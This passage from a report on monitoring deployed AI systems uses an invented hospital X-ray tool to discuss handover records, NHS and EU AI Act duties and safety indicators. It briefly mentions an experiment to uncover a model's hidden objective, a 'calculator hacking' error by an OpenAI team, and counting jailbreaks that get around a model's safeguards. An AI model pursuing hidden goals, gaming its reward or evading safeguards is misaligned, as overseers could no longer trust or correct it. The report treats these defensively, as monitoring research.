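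Part of the method still works when the failure rate is unknown. The monitor can assume a bad case and work back from the harm that people will tolerate to a checking interval. The faulty update in the earlier example caused 100 extra missed cases a month. If the hospitals and the provider will tolerate 50 in total, detection and repair together can take no more than half a month. A quarterly check would be far too slow, regardless of how likely such an update is.

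### English health software: one standard for each side

England has two linked standards for the clinical safety of health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the system. The standards date from 2009 and the current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional. It also keeps a log of hazards and writes a clinical safety case report. The report lists the risks, the controls built into the system and any "transferred risk control measures", which the deploying organisation must assess and put in place. That organisation also looks for local risks, such as changes in workflow, poor training or problems connecting the software to other systems, and records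 how it will manage them.

This comes close to a handover, because the recipient has to make its own assessment as well as receive a document. Shahidipour, a regulatory specialist at NHS England, writes that manufacturers must send the report to deployers, but also advises deployers always to request it, which suggests that it doesn't always arrive.

Whether the standards apply can depend on how the provider packages the software. They cover medical software that is part of a health IT system, but not software embedded in a physical device, such as an X-ray machine, or a standalone medical program outside any health IT system. They would cover the invented X-ray tool if a hospital ran it inside its patient record system, but not if the scanner's manufacturer built it into the scanner. The tool could miss the same patients in either case, but with the built-in version the hospital might get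 only a statement of residual risks.

Health bodies only have to "have regard to" the current standards, although NHS England's consultation calls them "mandatory". Parliament has since changed the underlying law to require bodies to comply with information standards from July 2025, and to allow this duty to cover IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these stronger powers.

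NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported that the review began in December 2024, partly because of AI. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care organisations and clinical safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and all found important gaps, including in the governance of AI. Participants also asked for stronger monitoring after a system goes live and considered current enforcement insufficient. These are the views of people who use the standards, and NHS England does not report how often transferred controls are not carried out.

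A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026, according to the entry for DCB0160 in the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. It asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices in general, whether the guidance should extend to AI, and whether the standards should cover organisations' accountability for risks that can pass from one system to another. The last question directly concerns handovers. NHS England has promised to publish a response proposing how to approach the revision.

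### What exists for AI

The Norwegian Directorate of Health (Helsedirektoratet) makes handover a separate step in its guidance on introducing AI. *Handover with operational and management plan*, last updated in May 2025, describes this step as "transferring responsibility to those who will operate and manage the system". Before handover, the organisation must finish testing and training and assign all roles. It may need new roles for human oversight, performance monitoring and data quality, and it needs procedures for logging malfunctions and unexpected performance.

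The step is only a few paragraphs long and concerns the system as a whole. It does not require the testers to list individual risks or the limits of their evidence, or the recipients to accept anything. It also does not mention a budget or the power to switch the system off. A hospital could fill every role and follow the step fully, and its monitors might still never hear about the suspected problem with chest drains.

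Elsewhere in its guidance, Helsedirektoratet fills some of these gaps. It says organisations should keep the system's automatic logs and set up clear procedures for reporting incidents, and must tell the supplier about serious ones without delay. If performance declines, they can request an update, phase the system out or buy another. Helsedirektoratet does not specify how large a decline should trigger these responses.

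Developers already publish documents that could serve as part of a handover. One is the model card, a standard description of a trained model. Brajovic and colleagues list nine sections from the original proposal, including intended use, performance measures, evaluation data, and caveats and recommendations. A good model card therefore covers the evidence and its limits, but it is written for any reader, so no specific recipient accepts a task. The system cards that developers release with general-purpose models have the same drawback.

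The operation card, one of the cards that Brajovic and colleagues propose themselves, could serve as a monitoring card, a document for the people who watch the system in use. The use-case card already has some useful entries, in which developers name a contact person, review past incidents in similar uses and state the performance the system must reach before it goes live. But the contact person only answers questions, and the researchers deliberately leave out governance within companies, where managers decide on monitoring budgets and on who may stop a system. They tried the cards on three use cases and interviewed certification bodies. This provides some evidence on whether people can fill in the cards, but little on whether monitors who have them find problems sooner.

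To serve as a handover record, a monitoring card would need to be signed and to specify a budget and who has the power to stop the system. The provider and the hospital would have to negotiate these terms before release, but they wouldn't need new technology.

### A handover record for the X-ray tool

The suspected risk with chest drains is a good example because the evidence for it is incomplete. Everything in this example is invented. Suppose one of the three test hospitals noted which patients had a drain. Among 60 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, the tool found 51, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 94%, which includes the tool's overall 92%, so the testers can neither confirm the problem nor dismiss it.

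Suppose also that 40% of patients with a collapsed lung have no drain. The 20 hospitals then see 400 such patients a month. The handover record might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The tool misses more collapsed lungs in adults without a chest drain than its overall 92% sensitivity implies |
| Evidence | The tool found 51 of 60 such cases; researchers have seen the same weakness in a similar model |
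| Limits | One hospital, few patients; plausible range 76% to 94% |
| Task | At five hospitals, radiologists record their finding before they see the tool's result, and note any drain, until they have 400 confirmed cases without one |
| Alarm level | The tool flags fewer than 355 of the 400 |
| Action | The provider adds a warning to every result at all 20 hospitals, and the certifier reviews the certificate |
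| Deadline | Four months; if the result is late, the provider adds the warning anyway |
| Recipients | The provider's head of product safety accepts the study; each of the five heads of radiology accepts the readings at their hospital; all six sign |
| Data | Weekly: the tool's result, the radiologist's finding, any drain, and the make of scanner |
| Money and skill | The provider pays for a study coordinator, a statistician and the radiologists' extra time |
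| Authority to stop | The head of product safety can switch the tool off everywhere; each head of radiology can switch it off locally |
| Route back | The test team gets monthly figures; the coordinator reports an alarm to the team, the certifier and all 20 hospitals within one working day |

The five hospitals see about 250 collapsed lungs a month, 100 of them in patients without a drain, so the study needs four months to reach 400. If the tool's true sensitivity in these patients is 92%, it would detect fewer than 355 of the 400, and so trigger the alarm by chance, in only about 1 in 100 such studies. If its true sensitivity is 85%, it would trigger the alarm in about 98 in 100.

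The study could fail unless the radiologists record their finding before seeing the tool's result, because a case is counted only if somebody recognises it. Suppose the true sensitivity is 85%, and radiologists who have seen the tool's result catch only half of the cases it missed. Of every 100 patients with the condition, the tool finds 85 and the radiologists find 7.5 of the remaining 15. The apparent sensitivity is then 85 / 92.5, or about 92%, and the problem is no longer visible in the data. If the radiologists read carefully and catch 90% of the misses, the apparent sensitivity is about 86%, close to the true value.

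Waiting for the answer also puts patients at risk. If the true figure is 85%, the tool misses 28 more cases a month across the 20 hospitals than it would at 92%. Over four months of study and one month to act, that adds up to 140 cases. If the radiologists catch 90% of those, 14 patients go undiagnosed. Running the study at all 20 hospitals would take one month and reduce the 140 to 56, but every hospital would lose the benefit of early flags during that month. Either choice is defensible, and the six people who sign should see both numbers before signing.

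### When the recipient cannot meet a condition

Another entry on the testers' list is that hospitals report scanner updates. Suppose the certificate makes this a condition of use, so a hospital must report each update before using the tool on the updated scanner. At one hospital, the scanner's manufacturer installs updates remotely at night without telling anyone. The head of radiology wants the tool and signs the standard contract anyway.

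No handover has taken place, because the hospital cannot access the information it needs for the task. Nobody is watching for updates, and the condition is only a disclaimer that lets the provider cite the signature after a missed case.

The provider might object that the hospital promised to do the work and could have refused. If recipients can cancel a handover by claiming they were unable to do the work, careless ones will claim this after every accident. This objection has some force in deciding who should pay compensation, but it doesn't protect patients. The certifier can avoid most of the dispute by checking beforehand whether the hospital can do the work. It could ask when the scanner last received an update and how the hospital found out. If nobody at the hospital knows, the condition needs to change.

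The 2018 edition of the railway standard EN 50129 offers one way to do that. If the climate is too harsh for the equipment, the supplier can agree with the duty holder to control the climate around it. The hospital's equivalent would be a contract that requires the scanner's manufacturer to announce updates.

Building the check into the product, as the FAA prefers for aircraft, may work better. If each image file records the scanner's software version, the tool can compare it with a list of tested versions and withhold its result if the version is not on the list. Testers can try this out before release. However, after every scanner update, the tool stops working until the provider has tested the new version. The check would also miss changes a technician makes to the image settings without changing the software, but hospital staff know about those changes and can report them.

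A hospital that can't report an update in advance may still be able to meet a weaker condition. Suppose it always learns of an update within a week. It sees about 50 collapsed lungs a month, so an update that cuts sensitivity by ten percentage points would cause five extra misses a month, or roughly one in that week. The certifier might accept that risk if radiologists still read every X-ray. If the certifier won't, and neither the manufacturer nor the provider will change anything, the certifier should exclude that scanner from the certificate.

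## Who must do the monitoring

Effective monitoring requires a legal duty to watch the system, the ability to see how it is performing, and the power to stop or repair it. The hospital that signed for scanner updates it never heard about had accepted the duty but could not perform it. People use "responsibility" for all three requirements, so several parties can be responsible for a risk that none of them is monitoring.

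Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops raised the same problem, asking who should monitor, who is responsible for remediating incidents and, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Participants also asked how to reduce the burden on end users and make monitoring more collaborative. NIST lists all of these as open questions.

### Duty, sight and power

For a high-risk AI system in the European Union, the main parties compare roughly as follows:

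| Party | Legal duty | What it can see | What it can stop | Reasons to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Monitor the product throughout its life; report serious incidents | The model, and whatever customers share | The product everywhere, if it runs on the provider's servers | Lost sales, lawsuits |
| Deployer | Watch its own use; warn the provider and the authorities | Its own cases and often, later, the correct answers | Its own use | Its staff's mistakes may come out; it may lose a useful tool |
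| Independent body | Mostly what a contract or certification scheme sets | What others let it see | The certificate, if it issued one | The provider may be its client |
| Regulator | Supervise and enforce | Incident reports, and what it demands or finds in inspections | Sales and use in its territory | It may have missed the problem earlier |

No party has everything it needs to monitor a system alone. Suppose the invented X-ray tool runs on the provider's servers, and the provider sees every image and every flag but not the radiologists' reports. In a normal month it counts about 5,870 flags, both correct and false. If the tool's sensitivity falls from 92% to 82%, the count drops to about 5,770. But the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 74, so chance alone produces a count that low about one month in eleven. The provider would probably not notice that the tool was missing 100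 more patients a month.

Each hospital has its radiologists' reports but too few cases to measure the tool's sensitivity precisely. With 50 collapsed lungs a month, its estimate has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. If all 20 hospitals send their results to the provider, the margin shrinks to about 1.7 points and a ten-point fall is obvious, provided radiologists read carefully enough to catch the tool's misses. The provider also has to keep the hospitals' figures separate. If sensitivity falls to 72% at one hospital and stays at 92% elsewhere, the average across all 20 is still 91%, although that hospital's misses have risen from four a month to 14.

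Monitors also differ in their power to act. A head of radiology can stop using the tool the same afternoon. Regulators can force a product off the market, but they usually need longer. For some AI systems, national authorities in the EU must ask the European Commission's AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to tell them whether it will.

Those who see a problem may prefer not to report it. Workshop participants told NIST that organisations lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. They also asked how far companies can be trusted to monitor their own compliance. A hospital that reports that an AI system missed a collapsed lung may have to explain why its radiologist missed it too. Academic researchers have the opposite incentive, because finding a serious fault makes a better paper than finding none. Regulators have no commercial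 interest in the systems, but they rely heavily on reports from organisations that do.

### Should the testers also be the monitors?

The main argument for having the testers also do the monitoring is continuity. The people who tested the X-ray tool noticed the problem with chest drains, and they remember which of the 500 cases were hard to judge. A handover record can include the suspicion about drains, but probably not everything they learned from the hard cases. Testers who keep using the same method also produce figures that are directly comparable with the test results. The OpenAI team discovered its forecasting error on calculator hacking this way. Experts are also scarce, and a separate monitoring team may be less competent.

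But a bad result in operation suggests that the testers got something wrong. People who signed off on a score of 92% have a reason to explain away a score of 85% in operation, and can usually find an explanation, such as unusual patients, poor images or bad luck. Merck's theory that naproxen protected the heart was plausible, but it also cleared Merck's own drug, rofecoxib. Even impartial testers may overlook the same kinds of failure in operation that they did not think of in the test.

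Investigators can still find excuses for a bad result when the alarm level is fixed in advance, although defenders of continuity can reply that a fixed level leaves little room for them. Suppose the tool flags 353 of 400 cases in the study of patients without chest drains, which is below the alarm level of 355. If the investigators exclude two of the 47 missed cases as doubtful, and the tool flags the two patients who replace them, the count reaches 355 and there is no alarm. Having radiologists judge doubtful cases without knowing whether the tool flagged them can prevent this.

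The OpenAI team published its own error, which shows that testers can be candid about their mistakes. But this is weak evidence about testers in general, because a team that hid an error would not publish a paper about it.

Outside monitors have less reason to defend a system than its provider does, but they also see less of it. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Workshop participants added that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events" and asked how to build lasting arrangements for continuous ones. An outside body may also lack independence, since a certification body often has the provider as its client and has reason to defend the certificate it issued.

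Mixed arrangements divide the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes one for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The code separates responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. It also requires providers to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. One group can then manage a risk while another checks how well it does so, though both work for the same company.

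For the X-ray tool, the test team could design the drain study and do the calculations, while radiologists from outside the three test hospitals judge the doubtful cases. Under the handover record, all 20 hospitals already receive any alarm, but the provider pays the study coordinator who reports it. Sending the hospitals the monthly counts as well would be safer, because they could then check for themselves whether the figure has crossed the alarm level. A provider with a smaller product could move one tester to the monitoring team for the first few months, which costs much less and keeps some of the test team's knowledge.

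Testers should help to measure, but someone who did not sign off on the test should decide whether a result counts as an alarm. If only the testers can measure anything, letting them monitor is better than having no monitoring, as long as others can see the data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the monitoring duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that is covered by an EU law listed in Annex I.

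*Article 72* of the EU AI Act gives providers the main duty to monitor. They must set up a post-market (after-release) monitoring system and "actively and systematically" gather and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

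The provider bases this work on a written plan, which is part of the product's technical documentation. A company, such as a medical device maker, that already has a monitoring plan under one of the product laws can add the AI elements to that plan if the protection is equivalent.

The original Act told the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced that requirement with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers adapt their monitoring to their organisations. A hospital that buys from ten providers may now find their plans hard to compare.

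Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Vague instructions therefore give them little to monitor against. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authorities. They must also keep those of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

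*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises products on sale. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement affecting people in several countries. Providers can file an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

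A system can contribute to harm indirectly, as in the draft's example of an incorrect analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A provider therefore can't avoid reporting merely because a human made the final decision. But under the draft, a malfunction is reportable only if it led, or probably led, to one of the listed harms. A drop in accuracy below the figure in the system's technical documentation is a malfunction, but the provider need not report it under Article 73 if no such harm follows. Reporting under Article 73 is therefore a poor substitute for the regular measurement that Article 72 requires.

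The deadlines also start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that collects little data may have little to report. This is another reason the duty to collect data actively matters.

After an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. But until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the draft, these changes can include software updates and edits to log files. A provider that wants to repair a fault quickly should therefore keep the faulty version and its logs, and tell the authorities before it installs the repair.

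Most of Article 73 would not apply to the X-ray tool. For medical devices, the Act limits these reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules for reporting injuries. Providers of some other systems report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when they also make the general-purpose model the system is built on.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 does not cover police forces' "sensitive operational data", which means data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, if disclosing it could jeopardise criminal proceedings. This exemption is reasonable, since details of a live investigation could warn a suspect. But it may prevent the provider of a face recognition system from learning about some of the system's most harmful errors, such as matches that sent detectives after the wrong person.

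The exemption covers only particular data, not everything the police do with AI. A police force could count wrong matches for each ethnic group and give the provider only the totals, which would rarely endanger a case. An independent body with security clearance could check the counts. The draft guidance's examples of reportable breaches of fundamental rights include a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from certain ethnic backgrounds. A provider is unlikely to discover such a pattern without figures from the police.

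### When these duties begin

The 2026 amendment postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the Act. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements those systems must meet, and the duties of providers and deployers, including those in Article 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Lawmakers postponed them mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

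Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. On a literal reading, they have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists both articles as applicable from that date to high-risk systems under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. It describes the amendment as bringing these duties forward.

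The difficulty with this reading is that providers would have to monitor "high-risk" systems before the rules that define them apply, and check compliance with requirements that do not yet bind anyone. Deployers would not yet have to keep logs or report to providers.

Another provision counts against it. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that went on the market before the relevant Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every high-risk system now in use from Articles 72 and 73 for the time being, because they all went on the market before that date. The explanatory text says that more units of the same model can be sold "without any additional obligations". The provision's wording isn't entirely clear, because other parts of Chapter III already apply, but this seems the better reading.

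Published commentary doesn't settle the matter. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists four sets of rules that authorities can enforce from that date: those on prohibited practices, general-purpose models, transparency and AI literacy. It treats the high-risk rules as deferred and does not list post-market monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, but it predates the amendment.

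The guidance on Article 73 was also still a draft in late July 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. The Forum added that several member states had not yet appointed the necessary authorities, so some providers might not have known where to send a report.

A provider that starts monitoring now is safe on either reading. If it waits, it is probably still within the law, but when the duty begins it will have no record of how its system normally performs. The exemption for older systems could last for years. If the X-ray tool went on sale in 2026 and its design never changed significantly, the AI Act's monitoring duties might never apply to it, although the duties under device law would. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes.

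### When the provider has the duty and the hospital has the logs

Even when all the articles apply, the provider depends on data that it may have no right to obtain. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" but does not oblige them to provide it. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", but this duty does not include handing over logs.

The Act requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Union added fines for breaching this rule in 2026, though most free and open-source components are exempt. The Act has no equivalent rule for providers and deployers, so they have to agree on these terms in their own contract.

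The contract for the X-ray tool should first specify the data to be delivered. The most useful items are the tool's result, the radiologist's final finding, the patient's age group, and the scanner's make and software version. The contract should also set a delivery date and specify who pays for the work. Keeping logs for two years would be safer than keeping them for the legal minimum of six months, because the drain study alone takes four months and an investigation might not begin until it ends.

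Privacy law limits what hospitals can share. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Each hospital could instead send four monthly totals for each make of scanner: collapsed lungs that the tool flagged, collapsed lungs that it missed, false flags, and X-rays that it correctly left unflagged. The provider can calculate sensitivity and specificity from these totals without seeing patient records. It can't tell from them why the tool missed a particular patient, so the contract should also let the provider request images of missed cases, with identifying details removed, where the law allows.

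The contract can also make it easier for hospitals to report problems. A hospital should be able to suspend the tool for safety reasons without paying a penalty, and to share its findings with the certifier, the regulator and other hospitals. In return for its data, it could receive its own results alongside the average for all 20 hospitals. That would give its staff a reason to keep the data accurate, and would partly provide the more collaborative monitoring that workshop participants wanted.

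Contract terms depend on bargaining power, however. A small hospital may have to accept whatever a large provider offers, and a large hospital group may refuse to share anything. The certifier can avoid much of this by requiring hospitals to send the monthly totals as a condition of use. A hospital that did not send them could no longer use the tool under the certificate, and the provider would have no reason to offer a lucrative customer an exception.

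## Choosing what to track

The monthly totals that hospitals send to the X-ray tool's provider show how accurate the tool is, but not whether radiologists still read unflagged X-rays carefully or whether a scanner has new software. Each of those questions needs its own indicator, but practitioners often don't know which to choose. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines and wanted agreed thresholds for deviations from them.

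Measuring is often easier than choosing what to measure. Shen and colleagues point out that a metric is relatively simple to monitor once someone has specified it. But collecting every available metric doesn't remove the need to choose. According to Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

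### From a risk to an indicator

A monitor can start from a risk or an assumption, then choose a number to track and a person who must act on it. The table shows an example, with invented figures, for the assumption that radiologists read every X-ray carefully.

| Step | Entry for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Risk or assumption | Radiologists read every X-ray carefully, flagged or not |
| Path from cause to harm | They come to trust the tool, glance at unflagged X-rays and overlook a collapsed lung that the tool missed; the patient goes home untreated |
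| Observable point | How long an unflagged X-ray stays open on the radiologist's screen |
| Indicator | Median viewing time for unflagged X-rays, per hospital and month |
| Baseline from testing | 40 seconds at the three test hospitals |
| Alarm level | 30 seconds |
| Action | The tool hides its result until the radiologist has recorded a finding |
| Owner | The hospital's head of radiology |

The monitor can usually observe the path to harm at several points. Instead of viewing time, the monitor could count patients who return with a collapsed lung that both the tool and the radiologist missed. That count measures harm much more directly, but it rises only after someone has been hurt. Viewing time changes earlier, though it is weaker evidence because radiologists may also speed up as they gain experience. The baseline has to come from the tests or the first weeks of use. A monitor who starts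 measuring a year later may find a median viewing time of 28 seconds and assume it is normal.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, diagram the path from initiating events through a hazard to harm, including the barriers that should stop the sequence. Every event and barrier could have an indicator. Their indicators have a metric, a threshold and an exposure. The exposure is the number of uses or hours over which the monitor counts, and a count of two failures means little without it.

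Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. One barrier should switch off the camera-based guidance when the aircraft can no longer track the line safely. They suppose that this barrier failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, which gives a baseline of 75% success. They add one standard deviation to be cautious, which brings the target to about 83%, and settle on a threshold of two failures in ten taxi operations. The derivation is clear, but ten operations are too few for a reliable alarm, because a barrier that still worked 75% of the time would fail more than twice in almost half of all runs of ten.

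Chemical plants use a similar procedure, which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). Managers ask what can go wrong, which controls prevent it and what each control should achieve. To limit what they track, they look for the activities that staff must get right every time, the parts of a control that deteriorate and the tasks that staff perform most often. HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set the tolerance, which is how far a result can deviate before it triggers an alarm. Radiologists using the X-ray tool should therefore not choose the viewing time that triggers an alarm about their own work.

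### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator shows that something has already failed. In HSE's example of plant maintenance, the share of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule is a leading indicator, and the number of breakdowns caused by wear is a lagging one. HSE also counts near misses as lagging, because they show that a control failed even if nobody was hurt.

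Whether a sign is leading or lagging depends on which harm the monitor is concerned with. A fall in the X-ray tool's sensitivity is a lagging sign of a fault in the tool. It can also be a leading sign of patients going undiagnosed, as long as radiologists still catch most of the tool's misses.

Indicators also differ in what they measure:

- Performance indicators, such as sensitivity, measure how well the system does its job.
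- Indicators of assumptions, such as viewing time, measure whether the conditions behind the test result still hold.
- Indicators of safeguards measure whether a protection works when people need it. For the X-ray tool, one would be the share of crashes after which staff see the "not analysed" warning.

Leveson bases the choice of what to track entirely on the assumptions engineers make about a system's parts, users and surroundings when they judge it safe. Some of these assumptions are wrong from the start, and others become wrong later. Some changes are predictable enough that the monitor can schedule a check instead of relying on measurements to detect them. For example, if a hospital plans to replace its scanners in March, the monitor can schedule a check for that month. Leveson calls such planned triggers "signposts".

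HSE recommends setting a leading and a lagging indicator for each important control and comparing them. If the leading indicator looks fine but failures keep occurring, the control probably doesn't work. If the leading indicator looks bad but there are no failures, HSE concludes that the indicator is probably too far removed from the control that matters.

The second conclusion is risky when the harm is rare. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which operators relax a safety measure to save time, see no bad effects and relax it further. In their taxiing example, operators first let the aircraft stray further before the barrier switches off the camera-based guidance. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations but stays in the same official risk category. When they also delay the emergency braking, it rises to 24 per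 100,000, or 15 times the baseline. Even at that rate, about four in five runs of 1,000 taxi operations would pass without such an accident. A manager who stopped tracking the leading indicators because no accident had happened would lose the only warning.

### Indicators that test a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires companies to attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to their assurance case. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write the standard, defined SPIs more precisely with Aaron Kane in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). They define an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the assurance case. If the value is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false, and someone has to find out what is missing from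 the argument.

This definition excludes much of what companies measure. How smoothly a car corners matters to passengers, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. A camera's rate of missed objects isn't an SPI until someone has decided how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for.

An SPI also differs from an automatic shutdown because a single incident may not breach it. If the assurance case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, one car's incident may be the one allowed, and only the whole fleet's record can show whether there are too many. Likewise, one missed patient doesn't refute the X-ray tool's certified sensitivity of 90%.

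For the X-ray tool, the SPI for the claim "finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs in adults" would be pooled sensitivity, with a threshold of 90%. The SPI for the claim "hospitals use the tool only with tested makes of scanner" would be the number of X-rays taken on other makes, with a threshold of zero.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim can be false even when its SPI is within the threshold. For example, viewing time could stay at 40 seconds while tired radiologists notice less. An assurance case is also usually too large for every claim to have an SPI. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025), in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, suggest starting from the doubts about the case. They represent the uncertainty in each claim,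 look for arguments that could defeat the claim and base SPIs on those arguments. They demonstrate the method on a driving system for construction zones.

Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", indicators that test whether the chosen set of SPIs is good enough. One counts losses that occurred although no SPI for the lower-level claims had raised an alarm. For the X-ray tool, the monitor could check, for every overlooked patient who comes to light, whether any leading indicator had changed beforehand. This takes little work and can reveal a gap in the indicators that nobody suspected, but only after someone has been harmed. Ratiu and colleagues present the idea as initial work and report no results from a fleet.

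UL 4600 requires companies to track more than lagging indicators. It also requires them to record which product version each SPI measurement comes from, and to consider changing the SPIs when they update the software. The X-ray tool's monitor would need the same kind of record to link a fall in sensitivity to an update.

### NIST's categories as a check for omissions

Indicators derived from a list of risks cover only the risks on that list. The six monitoring categories in the NIST report can help reveal gaps. NIST meant the categories to organise discussion, so the examples for the X-ray tool do not come from NIST.

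| Category | What the monitor asks | Possible indicator for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Sensitivity at each hospital |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Share of X-rays for which the tool returns no result |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good outputs from it? | Viewing time for unflagged X-rays |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Unauthorised changes to the tool's files |
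| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and rules? | Number of children's X-rays that the tool analyses |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | How well trainee radiologists find collapsed lungs without the tool |

The hospitals' monthly totals all belong in the first row. Human factors deserve particular attention because they made up a larger share of the statements at NIST's workshops than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected them. A monitor who borrows indicators from published papers may therefore have few in the human factors row.

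Leveson wants each indicator to be traceable to at least one assumption and every check to help prevent accidents, so a monitor can leave a row empty if it records why. For example, a provider might leave the effect on trainees to medical schools, which are better placed to measure it.

### Key risk and key control indicators

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models worry about harms that few people have observed, such as a large cyberattack carried out with a model's help, so they can't wait for a lagging indicator. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows two measures from other industries. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the level of a risk, and is often the model's score on a set of dangerous tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work.

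Risk indicators and control indicators have thresholds that form an if-then rule. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must protect the model at a specified security level to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer can't meet this control threshold, it must stop development until it can.

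Any two of the tolerated level of risk, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. Suppose, in another invented case, that people make 1,000 harmful requests a month, that the model could give useful help with 10% of them, and that the developer will tolerate five successes a month. The safeguards then have to block 95% of the requests that the model could help with. If a better model could help with 20%, the safeguards have to block 97.5% of those, because blocking only 95% would allow ten successes, twice the tolerated number.

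The weak part is the link between a test score and real-world harm, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge is hard to quantify with current methods. The if-then rule is still useful without precise figures, because it commits the developer in advance to stronger safeguards for a more capable model.

The control indicator can mislead too. Campos and colleagues suggest counting jailbreaks per month, meaning interactions in which a user gets around the model's safeguards. The count rises when safeguards get worse, but it also rises when more people use the model or when the developer gets better at spotting jailbreaks. Dividing the count by the number of interactions corrects for increased use. To correct for better detection, the developer could run a fixed set of attacks against the live system every month, though attackers will move on to methods outside the set.

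Campos and colleagues propose keeping all this in a risk register that lists each risk's owner, planned actions, deadlines and resources. They also recommend watching for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more.

### Choosing on a limited budget

A provider can seldom afford to track every indicator on its list, so it can rank them by five criteria: the harm if the risk gets worse, the chance that it will, how well the indicator separates a good state from a bad one, how much warning it gives, and its cost. One simple method is to score each criterion from 1 to 5, multiply the first four scores and divide by the cost score. Multiplying makes sense because an indicator that can't separate good from bad is nearly useless, however serious the harm.

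The certificate requires sensitivity, and the hospitals' totals already supply it, so sensitivity doesn't have to compete. These are invented scores for five other candidates:

| Candidate | Harm | Chance of change | Separation | Warning | Cost | Score |
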